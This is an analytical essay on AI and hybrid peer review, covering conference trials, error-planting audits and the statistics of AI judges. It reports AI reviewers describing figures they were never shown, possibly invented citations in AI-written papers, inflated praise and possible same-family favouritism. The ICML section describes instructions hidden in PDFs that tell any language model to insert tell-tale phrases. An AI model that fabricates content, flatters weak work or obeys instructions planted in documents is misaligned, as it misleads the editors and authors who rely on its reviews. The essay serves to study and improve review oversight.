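King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, which reached opposite conclusions. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, and found that human reviewers made more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT. In a study by Zancanaro and colleagues, two editors of a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written. On five of the seven criteria, the editors gave better marks to the AI reviews, which came from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, than to those written by people.

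The two studies used different models and papers, and the cardiology study had only two editors. But their results may be compatible, because the *BMJ Open* study compared the range of points in the reviews, while the cardiology study compared editors' ratings of their quality. An AI review can be clearer and better organised than a human one and still raise a narrower set of points. For hybrid review, the range of points matters more, since an editor who already has one good review gains little from a second that makes the same criticisms.

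### Human agreement as a yardstick

Many tests of AI reviewers measure how closely they agree with people, but people do not agree much with one another. In 2021, two NeurIPS committees disagreed about 23% of the papers they both reviewed. Each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, much as in a similar experiment in 2014. The 2021 figures are consistent if each committee accepted about 23% of papers, because half of the disputed papers, or 11.5% of the total, were accepted only by the first committee and make up half of its acceptances. An AI reviewer that predicted one committee's decisions perfectly would still disagree with the other committee about 23% of the papers.

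Agreement on individual points is also low. An AI reviewer misses 73% of one person's criticisms, about the same as the 74% that another person misses. Fichtl and colleagues found that overlap was a third to a half lower at *Nature Communications* than at ICLR for both human and AI reviewers, so the figure depends heavily on the venue. As with Mueller's panels, agreement scores don't count valid points that only the models raised.

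Having experts rate each criticism avoids these problems but introduces others. When two scientists rated the same criticisms in the Nature-family study, they agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time and on the three levels of significance 59.9% of the time. Most criticisms were correct, so two raters who usually said yes would often agree by chance. After a common correction for this, agreement on correctness was only 0.28, but a measure better suited to lopsided ratings gave 0.82. Experts can therefore identify most wrong criticisms fairly reliably, but their judgements of significance are much less certain.

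Even perfect ratings of the criticisms in a review would not reveal flaws that every reviewer missed. To find those, evaluators need to know of some flaws in advance, for example by planting errors in the paper.

### Better reviews, worse reviewing

Two AI reviewers can catch fewer serious flaws together than two human reviewers, even if each AI reviewer catches more alone, when the AI reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose each human reviewer catches 40% of serious flaws and each AI reviewer catches 50%. Two human reviewers whose misses are independent catch 64% between them. If the misses of two AI reviewers have a correlation of 0.6, they miss the same 40% of flaws, so together they catch only 60%.

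The Nature-family study found signs of this. For each paper, the team counted the criticisms that earned full marks and that nobody else on the panel had made. Panels of three human reviewers averaged 3.9 of these per paper and panels of three AI reviewers averaged 1.8, although a larger share of each AI reviewer's criticisms earned full marks. Panels of two people and one AI reviewer also averaged 3.9, so replacing one person with an AI reviewer did not lower the average.

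The count understates what authors get from an AI panel, because it leaves out every good point that two reviewers share. If each shared point appears in two or three reviews and is counted once, the AI panel makes about 4 or 5 good points and the human panel about 6 or 7. The limit of five criticisms per AI review explains some of the remaining gap. The AI panel made 12.7 criticisms per paper, and the human panel made 25.8. Longer AI reviews would add more good points, but many would probably repeat one another.

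Uniform reviewing could have larger effects across journals than within a panel. Suppose an unusual but sound paper is submitted to three journals, and human reviewers wrongly reject such papers 30% of the time. If the journals' mistakes are independent, all three reject the paper 2.7% of the time. Now suppose all three use the same AI reviewer, which wrongly rejects only 10% of such papers but always gives a paper the same verdict. All three journals then reject 10% of these papers, nearly four times as many, even though the AI's error rate is a third of the human rate.

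The same uniformity helps to keep bad papers out. If human reviewers wrongly accept a flawed paper 30% of the time, three attempts give it a 66% chance of publication somewhere. If every journal uses the same AI reviewer, and it wrongly accepts 10% of such papers, the chance stays at 10% however many journals the authors try. Which effect matters more depends on whether a field loses more from rejecting unusual work or from publishing flawed work.

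This protection weakens if authors can run the same model themselves and revise until they get a favorable review. According to Turner, one policy King and Worthington suggest is for journals to publish an official AI prompt and have authors submit the resulting review with their paper. The editor would also get a second AI review from a private prompt and could call in human reviewers for hard cases. Authors would find it harder to prepare for the second review, but if the same model wrote both, the second would probably miss many of the flaws the first missed.

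## Ways of dividing the review between people and machines

A conference that uses both human and AI reviewers has to choose who reads a paper first, who sees whose review and who decides whether to accept the paper. These choices determine which mistakes can be corrected. For example, if people see only the papers that an AI reviewer rated highly, they can reject any bad papers among them but have no chance to accept a good paper that the AI reviewer rated poorly.

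### AI first, people second

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for AI-generated papers, used AI reviews to choose which papers to send to human experts. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 submissions. The organisers rejected 62 as incomplete and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each score the other 253 from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then read both kinds of review and accepted 48 papers.

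All three AI reviewers had the same prompt, which the team had tuned on past ICLR papers to bring AI scores closer to human ones. Their scores still differed widely:

| AI reviewer | Average score | Average distance from the human expert's score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The average correlation between two AI reviewers' scores was 0.48, so they ranked the papers somewhat similarly even though Gemini gave far higher scores. Gemini's review described one paper as "technically flawless", but the human expert suspected unfinished experiments or cherry-picked results.

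Gemini's high scores made it easier for papers to pass. If it gave a paper a 6, the other two AI reviewers needed to average only 3. The human experts probably rated the papers that passed much lower. No score can exceed 6, so if Gemini nearly always scored higher than the expert, an average distance of 2.73 between their scores means the experts averaged about 3.3 at most. Some drop is normal, because selecting papers with high AI scores also selects those the AI reviewers happened to overrate.

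The organisers could correct that kind of mistake, and they turned down 31 of the 79 papers. They had no similar chance with the 174 papers that scored below 4.0, because no human expert reviewed them. The probability that a good paper gets in is

P(it passes the AI screen) × P(people accept it, given that it passed).

If the screen passes 70% of good papers, even infallible experts cannot accept more than 70% of them. Human scores exist only for the 79 papers that passed, so nobody can use them to estimate how many good papers the screen rejected.

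Same-family preference could have affected the screen, because many authors used models from the reviewers' own families. GPT models contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Gemini and Claude models to 33.3% each. Averaging scores from three developers' models reduces the effect, since one reviewer's favouritism shifts the average by only a third as much. Bianchi and colleagues do not break down the scores by the model that wrote the paper, but the submissions and reviews are public, so anyone could check whether GPT-5 gave GPT's papers higher scores than the other two reviewers did.

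AI systems had led the work on every paper, so a general preference for machine writing would have mattered less here than at an ordinary conference. The process does not seem to have favoured the most automated papers. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but 14.9% of accepted papers, although the second figure is only about seven papers.

The organisers also ran an automated search for every cited work, a check that does not depend on a reviewer's taste. It flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in about 56% of the papers.

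### An AI review beside the human ones

AAAI's 2026 conference added an AI review to the human ones instead of using it to filter papers. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It was built on OpenAI models and reviewed all 22,977 papers in full review within a day, for less than $1 each. It assessed each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, with tools for running code and searching the literature, then criticised and revised its own draft. The final review was labelled as AI-generated and gave no score or recommendation. AAAI promised in its *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025) that people would make every decision.

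Each paper first received two human reviews and one AI review. According to AAAI's instructions to reviewers, senior committee members could read the AI review as soon as it was ready, and used all three reviews to decide which papers went on to a second phase. Reviewers could read the AI review only after their own reviews were due, and could then revise their scores. A model summarised the discussion for the senior members.

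Biswas and colleagues surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses, each about a single review. Respondents judged the AI review useful in 53.9% of cases and not useful in 20.2%. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

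That last figure mostly describes people who had already written their own reviews, so it is less reassuring than it seems. Ordinary reviewers supplied 1,305 of the 1,434 committee responses about AI reviews, and the other 129 came from senior members, who could read the AI review before making up their minds. People can also be influenced without noticing. Every paper in full review received an AI review, so there is no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews changed decisions.

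The team also tested the system on 783 copies of AAAI papers, each with an error planted by a model. According to a judge model, the system's reviews identified 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for reviews from a single prompt. The stage devoted to a paper's significance caught 53.2% of the errors on that topic, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%, so they left out some problems the system had already found.

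One system reviewed every paper, so any blind spot it had could recur across all 22,977 reviews. Its self-critique would probably miss the same things, because it also used OpenAI's models. The risk was greatest in the first phase, when each paper had only two human reviews and authors could not reply. A false criticism from the AI reviewer could help get a paper rejected before its authors saw the criticism.

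### AI advice on a finished review

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that commented on reviews instead of papers at ICLR 2025. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system suggested ways to make vague comments specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might already answer the reviewer's questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. It was not given the reviewer's scores and did not propose new criticisms. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could read the advice, and the reviewer could ignore it.

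The team randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which all, half or none of the reviews would get feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But the team chose these 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the advice, so the typical improvement was probably smaller.

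The feedback had no significant effect on average scores. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback, compared with 30.8% for the rest. This difference is not significant either, though the data are consistent with an effect of up to about 3 percentage points.

Of these arrangements, this one gives a model's preferences the least chance to affect the verdict, because the reviewer judges the paper before reading anything from the model. But the model comments only on the reviewer's existing criticisms, so it will not point out a fatal flaw that the reviewer missed.

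In a smaller test of closer collaboration, described in *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, Livaudais and Iourovitski recruited 133 people in 2024 to write or rate reviews of 100 manuscripts. On a scale from 0 to 5, reviews by a person working with GPT-4 averaged 3.9, compared with 3.3 for people alone and 3.1 for GPT-4 alone. People working with a tool from the researchers' own company had the highest average, 4.2. These ratings measure how good a review seems to a reader, so they are weak evidence of whether the person and the model missed the same flaw.

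### Matching by declared policy

ICML 2026 let authors and reviewers state whether they would accept AI assistance. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* that opinion was too divided for a single rule. In a survey with 74 responses, about 40% of past reviewers strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred limited use.

When submissions opened, authors required the ban for 29.4% of main-track papers and allowed either policy for the rest. ICML assigned each reviewer one policy for all of their papers. Papers that required the ban went only to reviewers working under it, while most other papers got reviewers from both policies. Authors who required the ban had to be willing to follow it if they also served as reviewers. ICML hid these choices from area chairs and barred them from using generative AI in their own work.

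This matching could concentrate favouritism if the authors who rely most on AI are also the ones who allow AI-assisted reviews. Kim and colleagues' figures give a rough estimate of the concentration. Reviewers under the permissive policy wrote about 34,000 of some 87,000 reviews, or 39%, all for the 15,191 papers that remained open to them. At the conference's average of 3.8 reviews per paper, those papers received about 58,000 reviews, so these reviewers wrote about 59% of them.

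The policies did not cleanly separate AI users from other reviewers, since 91.5% of permissive reviewers and 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a model. If these rates applied to everyone, people who used a model wrote about 63% of the reviews of an open paper. Without matching, the figure would have been about 49%. Now suppose that AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers by 0.2 points. Matching then raises the average score of such a paper by

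0.2 × (0.63 − 0.49) ≈ 0.03 points.

Sharma and colleagues' concern about ICML's matching is therefore reasonable in principle, but the effect was probably small, partly because ICML mixed the reviewers. If every reviewer of an open paper had used a model, the increase would have been about 0.10 points.

ICML also planned to compare average scores under the two policies and compensate for any systematic difference. That would catch general leniency but could miss favouritism towards some papers. Suppose a fifth of papers are AI-assisted, and AI-assisted reviews score them 0.2 points higher than other reviews do, but score the remaining papers 0.05 points lower. The average difference is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0, even though the AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers.

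To enforce the ban, ICML hid instructions in the papers' PDFs that told any language model to include two rare phrases in its output. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers by 398 reviewers who had broken the rules. But the test flagged only about 1.5% of reviews under the ban, while 22.5% of reviewers admitted using a model. The test catches someone who uploads the PDF and copies the output, but it misses most other uses. An author who requires the ban therefore cannot count on reviews being written without AI.

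### Separating criticism from rating

Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, argue that the reviewer who criticises a paper should not also decide how much the criticism counts. They expect weak judgements to persist however good reviewers become, because nobody can verify a paper's novelty or importance at the time of review. They propose that someone else check a judgement before it influences the decision.

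One proposal has two tracks that run separately. In the first, an AI system criticises the paper without scoring it. Human supervisors note where they agree, where they disagree and what the system left out, then form their own judgements. In the second, people write the criticism, and an AI system assigns the score that best fits each review. The system also checks whether the evidence supports the review's claims, whether the reviewer has understood the paper, and whether the problems the review raises are serious enough to affect the decision. An area chair receives the results of both tracks and decides.

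The proposal has been tried on only one borderline paper, using its four original reviews, four human supervisors, one area chair and ChatGPT-5.1. All four supervisors found it easier to check the AI's criticism than to write a normal review. The AI system found reviews whose scores did not match their reasoning. The area chair found the decision neither harder nor easier than usual. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the procedure can work in practice, not that it improves decisions.

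The supervisors' lighter workload may also be a weakness. Only two of the four chose to consult the paper. A supervisor who reads only the AI's criticism can judge whether it is clear and plausible but has little chance of noticing a flaw it omits. AI reviewers are prone to missing flaws, and they miss many of the same ones.

The track in which people write the criticism avoids that problem because they read the paper before any model comments on it. However, the AI that sets the score may respond to a review's wording, as AI reviewers do with papers. A paper could then get a different score depending on whether its reviewer stated harsh criticism bluntly or polished it with a chatbot. Using a different developer's model for each track would at least prevent one model's quirks from affecting both.

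### Anchoring and sealed judgements

Anchoring is the influence of an early number or opinion on a later judgement. In a 1974 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel in front of volunteers and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. An AI verdict contains real information about a paper, so a human reviewer has more reason to be swayed by it than by a random number.

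The evidence from peer review is less direct. Livaudais and Iourovitski told half of the people rating their reviews that AI might have been involved. Those people gave an average score of 3.0, while the others gave 3.7, so what readers hear in advance can change their judgement. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites research showing that people sometimes rely too heavily on AI suggestions and sometimes reject accurate ones.

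Models can also anchor on their earlier judgments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one AI system assessed many criticisms of the same paper in a single conversation. When several reviewers raised similar concerns about replication, it rated each one significant for nearly identical reasons, although the experts considered them only marginally significant. It seems to have repeated its first verdict each time.

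None of the conference trials described here randomly varied whether reviewers saw an AI verdict before or after scoring a paper. The 2026 NeurIPS experiment comes closest. It assigns reviewers to work without AI, with a model and little guidance, or with a model and structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them. The organisers log every exchange with the model, so they could check whether reviewers asked for an AI verdict before forming their own.

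A simple model shows what anchoring does to a panel. Suppose each of three reviewers reads the same AI verdict and submits

(1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × AI score,

where *w* is the strength of the pull. Let every person and the AI reviewer have independent errors with a variance of 1. The error of the panel's average then has a variance of (1 − *w*)²/3 + *w*².

| Pull of the AI verdict (*w*) | Correlation between two reviewers' errors | Error variance of the panel's average |
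|---|---|---|
| 0 (sealed) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

If three human reviewers see an AI verdict and move their scores slightly towards it, the panel becomes more accurate because the verdict works like a fourth opinion. If they move their scores too far, the panel becomes less accurate because the AI reviewer's error enters all three scores and does not average out. If the verdict also favours machine-written papers by *b* points and each reviewer gives it weight *w*, the panel's average shifts by *w* × *b*, and adding reviewers who read the same verdict does not reduce this shift.

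Sealed judgements can give a conference the benefit of a weak pull towards the AI verdict without the risk of a strong one. Reviewers submit their scores before seeing the AI verdict, and the area chair then averages the three human scores with the AI score. The error variance is again 0.25, and reviewers don't have to resist an influence they may not notice. The chair can also see where people and the AI reviewer disagree, which anchoring would have hidden.

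AAAI and Agents4Science both kept their human judgements partly independent of the AI reviews. AAAI withheld the AI review from its ordinary reviewers but not from the senior members who made the decisions. At Agents4Science, the experts did not read the AI reviews, but the conference had announced that only top-rated papers would go to people. An expert who knew this already knew that the AI reviewers had rated the paper highly.

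Sealing an official AI review does not stop reviewers from asking their own chatbots, as many did at ICML. ICLR's current rule requires reviewers to submit the assessment they first wrote themselves. This creates a record of what they thought before getting help, provided they are honest about what came first.

### Disclosure and explanation

ICLR required authors and reviewers at its 2026 conference to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for its output. It said it would reject papers that made extensive use of one without disclosing it. Agents4Science asked for more detail, and its authors reported AI's share of the work in each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper, in bands from at most 5% to at least 95%.

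Disclosure does not reduce bias by itself, but it would let organisers make sure that a heavily AI-assisted paper has at least one reviewer who works without AI. They could also test for favouritism without guessing from word frequencies who used a model.

However, authors who disclose their use of AI may be scored lower for it. Some AI reviewers gave lower scores to papers described as the work of AI agents, and people may react in the same way. If authors expect this, those who use AI most have the strongest reason not to disclose it. Checking their statements is also difficult, because detectors analyze only the prose. NeurIPS used a detector when it decided to reject 178 submissions (18.4% of the total) to its 2026 position paper track under its limits on AI writing.

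The program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission must therefore include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and no author may submit more than five.

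A video gives reviewers evidence about the author's understanding that they could not get from the text. Preparing it may also help catch errors, because an author who has to explain each step of a proof may find a gap that the writing model and the reviewing model both missed. But people can explain a false proof confidently, or read out a script that a model wrote. Public names may also lead reviewers to trust famous authors more, which double-blind review is meant to prevent. These rules are too new for anyone to have evidence of how well they work.

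### Spending a fixed number of human hours

Suppose two AI reviewers assess 1,000 papers, of which 300 are sound and 700 are flawed. Each gives the wrong verdict on 20% of both kinds, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 12% of papers, and they disagree on another 16%.

| AI verdicts | Sound papers | Flawed papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 216 | 84 | 300 |
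| They disagree | 48 | 112 | 160 |
| Both reject | 36 | 504 | 540 |

The conference accepts a paper only if both AI reviewers do, unless a person overrules them. It has 400 hours of expert time, and a careful review takes four hours, so the experts can review 100 papers. For simplicity, assume that the experts are always right and that the top-ranked papers are typical of those that both AI reviewers accept.

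| How the conference chooses the 100 papers | Flawed papers removed | Sound papers rescued after a split verdict | Sound papers rescued after two rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked papers | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed papers | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Random sample of all papers | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Checking the top-ranked papers protects the conference's reputation by keeping flawed work out of the programme, but it cannot reveal sound papers that the AI reviewers rejected. If the ranking is any good, the top 100 papers will also contain fewer than 28 flawed ones.

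Checking disputed papers corrects slightly more decisions in this example. One of the two AI reviewers must be wrong about each disputed paper, so every check helps show which reviewer to trust. But this method finds none of the 120 papers that both reviewers get wrong, which are the errors central to the echo-chamber risk.

The random sample corrects the fewest decisions, about 17, but it is the only choice that can reveal every type of error. It also lets the conference estimate how common each type is and correct the AI verdicts statistically. The estimates are rough with so few checks. If experts find four sound papers among 54 that both AI reviewers rejected, the true share of sound papers among such rejections could be anywhere from about 3% to 18%.

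Relying on disputes becomes riskier as AI reviewers grow more alike. If ρ rises to 0.9 and each reviewer's accuracy stays the same, the number of disputed papers falls from 160 to 32, while the number that both get wrong rises from 120 to 184. An organiser who tracked only disagreements would think the reviewers were improving.

A sensible compromise is for human reviewers to spend most of their hours on disputed or top-ranked papers and some on a random sample of the papers that the AI reviewers rejected. Agents4Science could have done this with little extra work. If its experts had also read 20 random papers from the 174 that fell below the cut-off and found none worth accepting, the organisers could have been 95% confident that the AI reviewers had wrongly rejected no more than about one in eight of the 174.

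## Checking automated verdicts against outside evidence

A conference can compare AI verdicts with expert ratings of a random sample of papers. Other checks do not depend on any reviewer's opinion. Experimenters can plant errors in papers and see whether AI reviewers find them, a computer can check every step of a formal proof, and running a paper's code can show whether it reproduces the reported numbers. These checks can expose a mistake that every AI reviewer shares, but they cover only some of the ways research goes wrong.

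### Planted errors

A seeded-error test needs reviews of the unchanged papers as well as the altered ones, because a reviewer that objects to everything will catch every planted error.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, used 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all of which appeared after the models' training data ended. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered copies. The altered copies contained 357 errors in all, normally four each: one in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one more general error, such as a methods section that contradicts the results. One subtle error changed a ratio in an abstract from 0.34 to 0.35, and a blatant one changed 14 galaxies to 140.

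The team tested twelve AI reviewers. Some were ordinary models with either a one-sentence prompt or a prompt of nearly 6,000 words that explained what to check and how. Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, could also run code and fetch papers. Skepthical, the team's own system, combines models from three developers and has to verify some claims with code, algebra software or the cited papers. In the table, false alarms are clearly wrong objections as a share of all the objections a reviewer made to the clean copies.

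| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, astrophysics | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
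| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

With the same short prompt, GPT-5.5 detected errors at a rate about 50 percentage points higher than Gemini did, so a conference has to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 2% of the errors in either field. A model can therefore learn to write like a reviewer without learning to check a paper.

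Mathematical objections were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of them were false for clean astrophysics papers and 67% for clean machine learning papers. Detecting more errors can also mean raising more false alarms. A medium-length prompt that only named the four kinds of error raised GPT-5.5's detection rate in astrophysics to 68.9%, but with that prompt 17.1% of its objections to clean papers were false.

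The totals also depend on which errors the testers choose. The subtle general errors in this test included typos. In machine learning, the stronger reviewers found 71% of the subtle general errors but only 45% of the next grade of errors, which included contradictions between methods and results, and references to nonexistent evidence.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used harder errors. A model identified the main claims of papers from ICML 2025 and altered the text to undermine one of them, producing 713 flawed papers. Five models then searched each paper and listed up to ten suspicious passages. GPT-5 did best, listing the planted error 39.1% of the time, but its top-ranked passage was right only 9.0% of the time. It typically listed nine passages, so an editor would have to read a lot of text for each planted error it found. Some of the other passages may contain real mistakes,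 but the test included no clean copies, so it can't be used to estimate how many.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the lowest detection rates. Two older models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 55 ICLR 2026 papers containing 145 errors and found 12.1% of them. Telling the models to cross-check numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Giving them the figures as well as the text raised the scores they gave the papers but lowered the detection rate. When they had no figures, half of their reviews described the figures anyway.

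### Planted and real mistakes

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) compared planted errors with real ones. They used a model to map how the claims and evidence in 257 conference papers depend on one another, then used the map to plant 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Their own AI reviewer, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, wrote four reviews of each paper. When the contradiction was in a main claim, at least one of the four reviews identified it in more than 70% of the papers. Detection rates were generally lower for less important claims.

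The team then ran the reviewer on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of a mistake. Its review matched the author's reason for withdrawing the paper in 16.1% of cases, or 26.1% including similar concerns. Three other systems did worse on both measures.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of papers. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the reviewer was designed for machine learning papers. Some withdrawal notices were also vague. The only detail in one was that a lemma was flawed, and a review that had questioned the proof of that lemma received no credit under the stricter count.

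Planted contradictions are probably easier to find than real mistakes. When people read 50 of them, they judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding text. The correct version also usually remains elsewhere in the paper, so a reviewer can find the contradiction by comparing two passages. But an author who believes a false lemma will use it consistently, so a reviewer has to know or work out that it is false. Detection rates for planted errors are therefore better for comparing AI reviewers than for predicting how many real mistakes they will catch.

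### When a model sets the test and marks it

Models proposed or wrote the planted errors in all four studies and did much of the grading. The tests therefore leave out any kind of mistake that models don't come up with, and AI reviewers can score well even if they all miss mistakes of that kind.

Xi and colleagues tried to avoid easy errors by having the model that planted the errors search for them and discarding those it found. After all the filters, 32% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 5% of GPT-5's remained. GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's errors and 30.9% of its own, a relative drop of 30%. The other four models also did worse on GPT-5's errors, with drops of 26% to 42%. If the errors GPT-5 missed were hard only for GPT-5, the other models should have found them easier than GPT-5 did, but they did not. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would errors that are hard for any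 reader.

Grading is less of a problem when the grader has an answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to decide whether each review had found each planted error, and the judges' votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. The judges showed no sign of favouring reviews written by models from their own family. One of the researchers also graded the reviews of one paper without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with 127 of the 132. In the other five, the judges had credited a review with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed.

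The judges agreed much less without an answer key. Their votes on whether general objections to the clean papers were justified correlated at only 0.32 to 0.58, so the false-alarm rates are less certain than the detection rates. For mathematical objections, the team used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which were false. This may bias the results in Skepthical's favor, since some of its objections come from the same module.

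In Alharbi's study, Pixtral-Large proposed the errors, reviewed the papers and judged whether the reviews had found them. It also found more errors than Qwen, 18% compared with 11% when both had only the text. Pixtral may be the better reviewer, the errors it proposed may have been easier for it to find, or it may have judged its own reviews too leniently. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92.1%. This makes a large bias towards its own reviews unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest one.

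Testers could reduce the problem by having people plant some of the errors, or by using more mistakes that authors have admitted. Both cost more per error, and a model's training data may include public withdrawal notices for the admitted mistakes.

### Correcting the total with expert ratings

A conference may also want to know what share of its submissions are sound, which a detection rate for planted errors does not measure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to estimate this share from an imperfect judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Experts rate a sample of the papers the AI screen has also judged. Comparing their ratings with the screen's verdicts gives its sensitivity (the share of sound papers it passes) and its specificity (the share of flawed papers it rejects).

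The papers that pass are a mixture of sound papers and flawed ones that the screen let through:

pass rate = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true share of sound papers gives

true share = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a screen passes 60% of papers, and it passes 90% of sound papers (sensitivity 0.9) and rejects 70% of flawed ones (specificity 0.7). The true share of sound papers is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3/0.6, or 50%. Out of 1,000 papers, 500 are sound and 450 of those pass, along with 150 of the 500 flawed ones. The formula corrects the total but can't identify which 150 of the 600 passing papers are flawed.

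The estimate is also less precise than it looks. If the experts' sample contains 100 sound and 100 flawed papers, the 95% interval in this example runs from about 40% to 60%. The estimate is much less precise when the screen is very lenient, because the denominator is then close to zero. With a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.05, a change of one percentage point in the pass rate moves the estimate by 33 points. Many AI reviewers accept nearly everything, so their verdicts provide little information even after correction.

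The same arithmetic applies to an AI grader in a seeded-error test. Teo and colleagues used o3, an OpenAI model, to decide whether each review had found the planted contradiction. In a check, o3 recognised 86.8% of the correct finds and was right 99.9% of the time on papers with no planted error. At these rates, a measured detection rate of 70% implies a true rate of about 81%. The true rate would be lower if o3 gives false credit more often to reviews that come close to the planted error.

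A conference should estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for AI-generated papers. Suppose the specificity of 0.7 comes from human papers, but the screen is biased toward machine prose and rejects only half of the flawed AI-generated papers. If 60% of AI-generated papers pass and the sensitivity is still 0.9, the share that is actually sound is (0.6 + 0.5 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.5 − 1) = 25%. With the rates from human papers, the conference would estimate 50%, because the correction wouldn't account for this bias.

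*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators who use an AI judge to compare several models' answers need a specific reason to use one set of rates for all the models. When two models are nearly tied, even a small leftover bias can make the worse one look better. The same could happen when a conference compares the quality of human and AI-generated papers.

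The rates also need re-estimating whenever the reviewing model or its prompt changes. Verdicts on the same papers can shift by about 50 percentage points between model versions, and in Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the longer prompt alone raised Claude Code's detection rate by more than 30 points. New writing models can also change the rates if their flawed papers are harder to recognise.

The correction treats experts' ratings as the truth, so it can only bring the total to what experts would have found. It can't account for flaws that both the experts and the AI reviewer miss.

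### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a stricter test. An author can write a theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, in enough detail for a small program to check that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The result does not depend on which model wrote the proof or how familiar the prose is.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release includes Lean proofs, but not for every result.

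OpenAI does not seem to have had experts approve every paper before the release. It says it consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the results, and set up procedures for revising the papers. The collection's README warns that results without a formal proof may contain errors and that the level of verification varies (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The advisers called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026).

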